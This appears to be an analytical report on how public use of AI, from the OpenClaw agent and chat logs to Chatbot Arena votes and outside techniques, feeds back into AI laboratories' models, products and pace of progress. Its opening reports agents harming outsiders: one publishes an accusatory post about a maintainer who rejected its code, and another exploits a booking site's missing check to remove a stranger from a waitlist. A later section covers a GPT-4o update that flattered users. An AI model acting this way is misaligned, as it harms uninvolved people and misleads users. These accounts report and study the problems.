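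Agents sometimes harmed people who had never chosen to use them. Willison (2026) describes how Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account that was apparently an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In August, Willison (2026) quoted an agent that was trying to get its owner a place at an Australian gym. It found that the booking site didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed another person from the waiting list and told its owner that he had moved up from fourth to third.

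As models improve, such accidents become rarer per action, but people also tend to let agents do more. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day and makes a harmful mistake in one out of 1,000. The chance of at least one harmful mistake is about 10% in a day (1 − 0.999^100) and 95% over a month. An agent can therefore be reliable enough for daily use but still unsafe with an inbox that has no backup.

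Developers have responded by having a separate system approve an agent's actions. When Meta's personal agent, Muse, proposes an action, a component called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small step start approving without looking, so Muse asks only about the more sensitive ones. Steinberger gives his private agents a lot of freedom, but at work each agent has to justify actions, such as sending a file, to a second agent that acts as its guardian.

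### From one man's project to a foundation

Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft all approached Steinberger after OpenClaw became popular. In February 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI and would transfer OpenClaw to a new independent foundation, as Willison noted. OpenAI gained the project's creator but not control of the project. TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* reports that he has worked on personal agents there since. The $10 million was his estimate for a single month, a sum few independent developers could afford.

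Volunteers kept working on OpenClaw without him in charge. Version 2.0 came out in late summer 2026 after nearly seven weeks without a release, though the project had averaged almost one every two days. The new version was easier to install, had a rebuilt browser app and let several people share one agent's work. The project credited 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and the release included more than 16,000 accepted changes, about half of all those in the project's history.

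That is far more outside help than open-weight models usually get, because OpenClaw is ordinary software. But people did less of the work than the number of changes suggests. In InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*, Steinberger says the team had spent two months moving its programming onto a shared OpenClaw agent. InfoQ also found that some users reported smooth upgrades while others lost their automations.

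Techzine doubted that the new version would revive the excitement. OpenClaw had 388,000 stars by then, compared with 239,000 for Hermes Agent, a later open-source rival, but OpenClaw's stars and website traffic had levelled off since March. Stars and traffic don't measure how many people still use it. By OpenClaw's first anniversary in November, the foundation was trying to win business customers, according to The New Stack's *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

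### Which products followed OpenClaw?

Many companies released personal agents after OpenClaw became popular, but Steinberger does not deserve credit for all of them, because the laboratories already had agents. Anthropic's Claude Code, which edits and runs programs on a user's computer, came out earlier in 2025, as did ChatGPT Agent and Manus, an agent from a start-up. All three could use tools in a loop, and Steinberger's first version of OpenClaw ran on an Anthropic model.

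The evidence that OpenClaw influenced later products varies from one to the next.

| Product | Before or after OpenClaw | Connection to OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Before | Cannot have copied it |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | Before | Cannot have copied it |
| MiMo Claw (Xiaomi), ThinQ Claw (LG) | After | Built directly on OpenClaw |
| Muse (Meta) | After | Meta's head of product acknowledged its influence |
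| Dots (OpenAI) | After | OpenAI had hired Steinberger to work on personal agents |
| Gemini Spark (Google) | After | Similar product, released later |

Among the large laboratories' agents, Muse has the best-documented link to OpenClaw. According to trend, Meta's head of product said that OpenClaw had substantially influenced his thinking while he was developing Muse. Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’* cited an earlier report that Meta wanted to make a consumer version of OpenClaw, partly because the original was too complicated for most people. Gemini Spark came after OpenClaw, but that is weak evidence of influence, since Google could have had the same idea independently or begun work earlier.

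Custom GPTs and Claude Skills both existed before OpenClaw, so OpenAI and Anthropic at most extended them in response to it, although Techzine argues that the companies reproduced OpenClaw's strengths in these products.

OpenClaw was new mainly in how it combined existing features. It put an agent inside the messaging apps people used every day, kept it running, and gave it access to their accounts. It was also free and open, though users still had to pay for the model. Steinberger told *trend* that the idea might have spread less widely or more slowly if he had kept the code closed. He added that people didn't need to read the code to understand the idea, which also made it easy for a laboratory to copy.

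The companies had been promising agents since 2024, so they would probably have built something similar without OpenClaw. But OpenClaw gave them evidence that many people wanted a personal agent and would put up with a difficult installation and serious risks to have one. That may have brought products such as Muse forward by some months, but hardly by much more, because the models of a year or two earlier would have made poor agents.

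The evidence of public influence is stronger for agents than for chain of thought, and the influence was faster. Muse appeared about seven months after OpenClaw became popular, whereas Google's paper on chain of thought came 18 months after the AI Dungeon players' posts. But the laboratories learned about a useful product, not how to make a model more capable.

They also brought it to people who would never have installed OpenClaw. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* cites an estimate that people downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, roughly seven times the number of stars OpenClaw had received since its release. Dots runs on a separate computer in OpenAI's data centres unless the user connects their own. When it looks for useful things to do without a request, it can read from connected apps but can't send messages or change anything.

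## How does public use feed back into the large laboratories?

The laboratories learned from OpenClaw what people wanted from an agent, and ordinary use can also help them indirectly. They can train models on conversations and ratings, and get ideas for products from what outsiders build. Customers' payments help pay for computing, and one company's popularity pushes its competitors to work faster.

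### How conversations become training data

If a teacher rewrites a chatbot's clumsy comment on an essay, the laboratory can fine-tune its next model on her version. If she only presses the thumbs-down button, it can still use her rating in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a process in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Different signals measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

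A company can also train a model to predict ratings, so that it can score answers nobody has rated. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained chatbots with predictions of whether a user would give an answer a "Love" reaction. In a test on real users, chatbots received more Love reactions when these predictions had more weight in training. The largest increases came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, and the training seemed mainly to change the chatbots' personality. This makes a chatbot more pleasant to use but probably no better at mathematics.

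Companies can train only on what their terms allow. The table summarises OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Company | Does it train on personal chats? | What happens when a user sends feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | It may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
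| Anthropic | If the user allows it | It keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | With the setting off, it still collects up to 24 hours of recent chats |

By default, OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on data from business customers or data sent through their APIs. This excludes much of the most inventive public experimentation. A start-up that builds software around a model normally pays for API access, so the laboratory won't train on its prompts and failures unless the start-up agrees. Hobbyists who program through a personal account are more likely to have their data used for training.

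In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic asked users to share their chats and said this would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning. OpenAI says that training on conversations improves ChatGPT. Neither company gives a figure for the improvement.

### What a million conversations contain

Public collections built by researchers show what this kind of data looks like. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. In about a year they collected 1.04 million conversations in 68 languages from roughly 205,000 IP addresses.

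In a sample of the English conversations, 62% were requests for help with writing, 14% were about analysis or explaining decisions, 7% were about code and 6% were about mathematics. At least one of two automatic detectors flagged more than 10% of users' messages as toxic. People also pasted in prompts from the internet meant to bypass the model's restrictions. One appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 addresses, so a large collection can be much less varied than its size suggests.

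Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on part of the collection. It scored 6.35 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 6.26 for Meta's own chat version of the same size and 7.94 for GPT-3.5. ChatGPT had written the answers in the training data, so the small model may have gained mostly by imitating a better one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much users' messages help a frontier laboratory.

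Raw logs also need cleaning. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge, irregular spikes in the number of conversations in a later version of WildChat. It used only data from before September 2024 to avoid most of this apparently non-conversational traffic.

### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, collects people's preferences between models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. To turn the votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a strength πᵢ. The chance that model i beats model j is:

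πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If one model has a strength of 3 and another has a strength of 1, the stronger one should win three quarters of their contests. The site finds the strengths that best fit the votes and converts them into points. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes. This method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as both have been compared with some of the same models.

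A laboratory can also use the Arena to test unreleased models and collect prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models there before it released Llama 4. They argued that a few companies could test many versions and publish only the best score. Many of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, as they acknowledge in the paper.

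Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model to test how much luck alone can raise a score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The organisers, now called Arena, replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only noise. But a company that can choose which score to publish can benefit from that noise by publishing the highest.

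The two sides disagreed more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, though elsewhere in the paper they report about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much variation the simulation assumes. It calculated that 50 tests and 3,000 votes would produce a gain of about 11 points, which would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. A lead of 11 points means winning about 52% of the votes, so by Arena's figures private testing matters only when models are nearly tied. Arena also argued that helping companies identify their best model is good.

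The dispute over who gets the data is partly about definitions. Arena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the activity and rejected a figure of about 9%. Singh and colleagues' 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding their 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%.

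To test whether data from the Arena is useful, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. They varied the Arena's share and kept the amount of training the same.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

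Arena pointed out that this experiment used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it doesn't measure success with human voters. It is still one of the few public measurements of how user data affects a model's performance. The data made the model much better at the kind of request Arena users make but didn't improve its general knowledge.

### Products that outsiders thought of first

In November 2023 OpenAI launched GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can customise with their own instructions. Its announcement, *Introducing GPTs*, explained that many keen users kept lists of carefully written prompts and copied them into ChatGPT by hand, a step that GPTs made unnecessary.

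Outside programmers contributed more directly to a feature called Structured Outputs. Programs that use a language model often need the model's answers in an exact format. Essay-marking software might expect "mark: 14" and fail if the model writes "I'd give this a 14". At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software can set to zero the probability of any token that would break the format, so that after "mark:" the model can write only a number. In July 2023 Brandon Willard and Rémi Louf published an efficient way to do this, which they had built into a free library called Outlines.

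OpenAI added the feature to its own service in August 2024. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* credited Outlines and four other open-source projects as inspiration. OpenAI reported that training alone got its model to follow complicated formats 93% of the time, and that blocking invalid tokens raised this to 100%. The outsiders' method therefore made the model more reliable for people building applications, but not more intelligent.

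When a laboratory adopts an idea from a free library, the library's developer may be pleased, but a start-up that sells the same thing may lose its customers. In a 2024 interview on the podcast 20VC, Altman warned that OpenAI would "steamroll" companies whose products only made up for the weaknesses of current models. Founders who believe him have less reason to fix those weaknesses, and more reason to keep their methods secret or specialise in work a laboratory is unlikely to take on.

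Inventors have long had to describe their ideas to sell them, which lets the listener use the ideas without paying. Cao (2025) argues in *Black Box Absorption* that people take the same risk when they develop ideas with a chatbot. The company may store the conversation, select it for review and train on it, and the model may then offer the idea to other people. There is evidence for only some steps in this argument.

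| Cao's claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Companies may train on what users type | Their terms confirm this for personal accounts, with ways to opt out |
| People review some of the conversations | Google confirms this for Gemini |
| Reviewers may favour unusually original ideas | Theoretical |
| A model may learn one user's idea and pass it on | Theoretical, with no measured case |
| Users can't find out whether this happened | Plausible but untested |
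| Inventors may stop sharing their best ideas | Theoretical |

Cao is right that opting out has limits. For example, according to Google's notice, a user's Gemini settings don't control whether Google uses their chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. But business and developer accounts, which a start-up would normally use, have stronger protection by default. The ideas in the documented cases of borrowing were also public. OpenAI could learn about Outlines by reading its code, and anyone can copy a popular product without seeing its maker's private chats.

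### What users' money buys

A laboratory can spend customers' payments on computing, and it can use its sales to persuade investors to pay for more. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published figures showing that the company's revenue and computing capacity had grown together.

| Year | OpenAI's annualised revenue | Computing capacity, in gigawatts of power |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 |
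| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 |
| 2025 | Over $20 billion | About 1.9 |

These figures don't show that revenue paid for the computing. Friar's own explanation was that more computing allowed OpenAI to serve more customers.

Customers can't have paid for most of OpenAI's research in 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion that year on computing for research and training, and another $2 billion on running models for users. The press reported revenue of about $3.7 billion. Investors covered the difference, probably attracted in large part by ChatGPT's popularity.

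Revenue has since grown greatly. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither figure is audited.

Most of this money comes from people and companies that want a finished product. Experimenters contribute by finding uses that others will pay for. Nobody has measured how much of the revenue depends on such discoveries.

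### How ChatGPT hurried its competitors

Google announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but gave the public only limited access to it. ChatGPT then reached a million users within five days of its launch. Three weeks later, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several teams to work on AI products. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and opened it to some users in March. In April it merged its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind.

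Pichai later said he hadn't issued a code red himself. In an October 2025 interview at a Salesforce conference, he said that Google's model hadn't been good enough in 2022 and that the company would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway. If he is right, the public's effect on Bard's release was quite small. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was more critical, saying in December 2025 that Google had invested too little in the technology and had been too afraid to release chatbots because they say foolish things. If Brin is right, Google might have waited much longer without ChatGPT. Both men were judging their own company's decisions in hindsight, so neither account is conclusive.

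ChatGPT also made it easier for Anthropic to release a model. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

Public enthusiasm therefore brought forward some releases, and probably some investment, at companies that already had the technology. OpenAI later faced similar pressure from Google. After Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, Altman declared his own code red and postponed other projects to improve ChatGPT.

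### When popularity is the wrong goal

A company that follows its users closely may neglect work they can't yet appreciate. Altman has said that OpenAI borrowed computing power from research to meet demand for its image generator in spring 2025. Companies can also spend effort on making a model likeable. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second in Chatbot Arena, while the version people could download ranked 32nd.

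The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

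Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has a weight of 1 − w, the honest answer's combined score is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering answer scores higher once w is above one third, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

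OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway. In its first statement after withdrawing the update, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

This was OpenAI's early assessment, and the company had made several changes at once, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Han and colleagues varied the weight on a single signal, so their experiment is clearer evidence that such signals can mislead. The version that gave Love reactions the most weight received the most of them, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people respond warmly to a friendly goodbye.

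Wide use also helped OpenAI notice the problem. It monitored early use and users' reactions for two days, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Afterwards, it said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block future launches even when users' ratings were good, and that it would let volunteers try some updates before everyone else.

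## How much faster does AI progress because of it?

Outsiders have influenced the laboratories' models, products and release dates, but nobody can directly measure how much later the same progress would have come without them, because that would require rerunning the years since 2020 with the public shut out. But for a single discovery, one can try to estimate how much it improved AI and how long the laboratories would have taken to make it themselves.

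### Turning a discovery into months

Laboratories improve their models by using more training compute and by finding methods that need less of it. Researchers combine the two into a measure called "effective compute". If a laboratory doubles its training compute and halves the amount needed for a given result, its effective compute quadruples.

If effective compute grows G-fold a year, it grows G^(t/12)-fold in t months. A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of g therefore improves a model as much as t months of ordinary progress, where:

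t = 12 × ln(g) ÷ ln(G)

| Compute-equivalent gain (g) | Months of progress if G is 5 | Months of progress if G is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 20 | 22 | 13 |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year and that better methods added a further factor of 2.83 a year up to 2023. Multiplying the two gives a G of about 12, so a fivefold gain would equal about eight months of progress. But using the formula means treating a gain on particular tasks as if it applied to everything a model does.

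The formula gives the size of an improvement, but not how long it can be credited to the public. Suppose an outsider publishes a technique worth eight months of progress. A laboratory adopts it at once, but would have found it three months later anyway. For those three months, its models are eight months ahead of where they would have been. After that, the outsider's discovery makes no difference, and it would have made none at all if the laboratory had taken more than three months to notice it.

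One early discovery therefore brings progress forward only once, and often only temporarily. The public has to keep making discoveries to keep AI ahead of where it would otherwise be. Even then, the pace rises permanently only if the laboratories would never have made some of those discoveries. Suppose the public finds two techniques a year, each worth one month of progress.

| What the laboratories would have done alone | AI's lead after 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years |
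|---|---|---|---|
| Found each technique 6 months later | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Never found any of them | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |

In the first row, the public finds two techniques a year, each half a year before the laboratories would, so on average one technique is in use that the laboratories would not yet have. In the second row, AI makes 14 months of progress every year, which is 17% faster.

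Where the time saved by public experimentation can be estimated, it is mostly short. Meta published a way of extending context windows in the same month that kaiokendev posted much the same method, and AI Dungeon players probably brought chain of thought forward by a few months at most. These estimates are possible because a laboratory, or someone else, had much the same idea independently. When a laboratory adopts an outsider's technique, as OpenAI did with YaRN, nobody can tell how long it would have taken to find its own.

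The calculation also leaves out knock-on effects. A technique that arrives early can help people find the next one sooner, attract customers whose payments buy more computing, or free a laboratory's staff for other work. These effects could make a short lead matter for longer, though nobody has measured them.

### What techniques are worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated the compute-equivalent gains of many post-training enhancements, which they sorted into five types: teaching a model to use tools, changing its prompt, building a scaffold around it, choosing the best of several answers, and producing better data for fine-tuning. They made these estimates by comparing results that other researchers had published, and ran no experiments of their own.

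Each gain is C′ ÷ C, where C is the compute used to train the enhanced model and C′ is the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to get the same score.

Researchers at Meta fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10²² calculations, and the fine-tuning added about 0.1% to that. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it did better than GPT-3, whose training took about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations, or about 20 times as many. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. On another set of questions, Toolformer outperformed a model with seven times its training compute. It gained almost nothing on translation, despite having a translation system.

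Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning a model for them typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute they estimate cost about $50 million, that is less than $500,000, or sometimes less than $5,000, which a determined hobbyist could afford. However, some enhancements made each answer 100 times as expensive.

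The highest estimates are probably too high. For chain of thought, Davidson and colleagues first compared versions of Google's PaLM and found gains above 9 on several tests. But Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which made it weaker than it should have been for its compute. When they repeated the comparison with newer models from Anthropic, they got gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven sets of questions and a meaningless result on an eighth. If G is 12, that reduces the value of chain of thought from over ten months of progress to between one and three. The questions may explain part of the difference, since few of the newer ones involved mathematics.

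A gain can also look enormous because extra training compute barely helps on a particular test. One calculation for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers, put the gain on a set of mathematics problems at a factor of 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these figures implausible. They also expected diminishing returns from combining enhancements, so three techniques worth a factor of 5 each would probably give less than a factor of 125 together.

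In a more recent estimate, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI (2025) found that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth about ten times the training compute. With G at 12, that is about 11 months of progress, although reasoning models cost much more to run.

### Who found them

Davidson and colleagues measured the value of enhancements and left the question of who tends to find them to future research. The affiliations of the researchers who published each technique partly show who does.

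| Technique | Type | Estimated gain | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using several tools (Toolformer) | Tools | None to over 20 | Meta |
| Using a web browser (WebGPT) | Tools | Over 13 | OpenAI |
| Looking up similar text while writing | Tools | Almost none to 43 | DeepMind |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | 2 to over 26 | OpenAI |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | 1.2 to over 67 | Google, after AI Dungeon players |
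| Auto-GPT | Scaffold | Not measured | Independent developer |
| Breaking a program into small functions (Parsel) | Scaffold | Not measured | Stanford |
| Searching through possible actions (LATS) | Scaffold | Over 10 | University of Illinois |
| Rating 100 answers and submitting the best | Choosing answers | Over 26 | OpenAI |
| Rating each step of an answer | Choosing answers | About 8 | OpenAI |
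| Selecting among candidate programs (AlphaCode) | Choosing answers | About 6 | DeepMind |
| Carefully cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | Data | 5 to over 67 | Google |
| Explanations from a larger model (Orca) | Data | About 10 | Microsoft |
| Coding puzzles written by the model | Data | Over 22 | Microsoft and MIT |
| Human examples and ratings (InstructGPT) | Data | None to over 3,900 | OpenAI |

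Large AI companies published 12 of the 13 techniques with an estimated gain, including one published jointly with a university. Hobbyists published none of the 13, although players had used chain of thought before Google did.

This count understates the public's contribution. Estimating a gain requires scores for the same kind of model at several sizes, which companies have but hobbyists rarely publish. The method also works badly for scaffolds, where outsiders have been most active. No amount of extra training would let a model book a table or run a chemistry experiment without a scaffold, so C′ can't be calculated for those tasks.

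Companies also made some of their discoveries using models built by outsiders. Meta's researchers built Toolformer on GPT-J, an open-weight model by the independent programmers Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki. Microsoft's researchers tested the coding puzzles on EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. Both companies could have used their own models, so the outside models probably saved them little time, but they made the results easier for others to check.

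Even with those allowances, the table suggests that outsiders have some of the ideas early and companies do most of the work of developing and measuring them. It is hard to reconcile with the public finding most of the valuable techniques.

### Old prompts on a new model

Public experimentation might matter more for benefiting from a new model than for inventing techniques. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning et al., 2025) tested how much of a new model's benefit depends on people changing how they prompt it.

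In December 2023, researchers recruited people online to recreate a picture by describing it to an image model, and 1,893 participants remained after exclusions. Each saw one of 15 target pictures and had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. Participants earned $4, and the best fifth received an $8 bonus. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 secretly rewriting every prompt first, without saying which system they were using. They then generated ten images from each prompt and used software to score how closely the images resembled the target.

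People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, and their prompts were 24% longer. To find out how much of the improvement came from the prompts, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3 and the DALL-E 3 group's prompts on DALL-E 2. The table shows each combination's average similarity to the target, compared with the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 2.

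| Model | Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Prompts written for DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0020 (not statistically significant) |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

Upgrading the model while keeping the old prompts produced 51% of the total gain (0.0084 of 0.0164). Jahani and colleagues attribute the other 49% to people adapting their prompts to the new model, though this share is less certain (p = 0.024). The whole gain was only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

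The split also depends on which change comes first, so, as with any co-invention, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. If the new prompts are introduced before the upgrade from DALL-E 2, the prompts contribute 0.0020, or 12%, and the model contributes 88%. The longer prompts helped only with a model that could follow them.

The third group did worse than the people whose prompts went to DALL-E 3 largely unchanged. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of having DALL-E 3, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 76%. GPT-4 often added details that weren't in the target picture or changed what the person meant. OpenAI designed the rewriting to improve images in general, but only the participants knew which image they wanted.

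Recreating a picture is an unusual task, however. The person can see the target, every extra detail in the prompt can help, and errors are visible within seconds. Someone who asks for advice or a computer program often can't tell whether a different prompt would have got a better answer. Rewriting the prompt might also help a person who has only a vague idea of the picture they want. Jahani and colleagues studied one upgrade of one kind of model, and they call for research on other tasks. Later chat models are better at working out what people mean, so users may have less need to adapt their prompts.

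The 49% doesn't measure how much the public speeds up AI either, because participants adapted within 25 minutes without special training, and OpenAI's staff could have done the same. The experiment supports the narrower claim that people get more from a new model if they experiment with it, and that a developer can't easily do this for them when it doesn't know their goals.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

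Prompts and scaffolds build on already trained models, so the pace of AI progress also depends on how quickly training improves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If this gain came from thousands of small improvements that anyone could test on a cheap model, outsiders could have contributed much of it.

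To look for those small improvements, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the transformer design itself, gave a factor of 21.7, but the changes combined reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9.

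The missing efficiency seems to come from changes that help more as training runs get bigger. Before Google published the transformer in 2017, many language models used a design called the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extended this trend to the size of training runs in 2023 and estimated a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching to an early transformer.

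A second change, which contributed a factor of 3.7, came from DeepMind's 2022 finding that companies had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The remaining changes contributed a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times. The two big changes account for 88% of that total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

Google and DeepMind made both changes. Outsiders would have struggled to make them, because a change that helps only in large training runs can look unimpressive in a small one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for people who trained small models, methods improved perhaps 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain they would expect from better hardware.

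This is the strongest quantitative evidence for a small public share, but it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues varied the estimated difference between LSTMs and transformers by 25% either way, and the two big changes still accounted for most of the gains. However, Ho and colleagues had looked for this kind of effect in the records of past models and judged it negligible. For small models, controlled experiments are better evidence than such records, but neither settles what happened in the largest models.

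*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another possible explanation. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they may have looked mainly for methods that work well at large scale. If so, the record reflects what people with a lot of compute searched for, and good methods for small models may exist that hardly anyone has looked for. The paper illustrates the dependence on scale with an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better methods. Doubling both raises it to 400. In this model, an outsider's better method would go unused until a laboratory had enough compute for it.

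The study by Gundlach and colleagues also stops in 2023 and covers only the main stage of training. It leaves out fine-tuning, reasoning and scaffolds, where the public does most of its work. The public could therefore account for a small share of progress in training but a larger share of progress in what people can do with a finished model.

### More code, but few more releases

If experimentation helps people find useful applications, some of the benefit should show up in the software they produce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted AI programming tools between 2022 and 2026. It compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

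The tools came in three generations. The first suggested the next few lines of code, the second edited code alongside the developer, and the third worked on a task alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| What developers produced | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 1,600% |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

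Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review code, decide what to build and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human work, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where C is code, H is human work and both start at 1. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

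The researchers also examined the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in some of the stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't grown on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps attract almost nobody. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need more time to discover the good ones.

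These results suggest that the number of experiments is a poor measure of useful innovation. A hobbyist who can build ten times as many prototypes still has to find out which of them anyone wants. But most of the software in the study has nothing to do with improving AI, and the study omits programs that companies write for their own use. A 30% rise in releases is also substantial, though it looks small beside 180%. Laboratory staff also have to review what their tools write, so the same bottlenecks may slow them too, and the study provides little evidence about whether outsiders or laboratories gain more.

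### Did the public cause the acceleration of 2024?

AI progress sped up after the public gained access to good models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Progress also sped up by 40% in October 2024 as measured by the non-profit METR, which estimates how long a task AI models can complete.

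AI progress did not closely follow the growth in public experimentation. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and LLaMA leaked the following March, so by mid-2023 many more people were experimenting than a year before. Yet the best model's score in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* rose only from 125.8 in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, to 127.3 in April 2024. By December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.3. The margins of error are wide, and the public's discoveries could have taken a year or more to reach new models. But because the length of that delay is unknown, it could explain a speed-up at almost any date.

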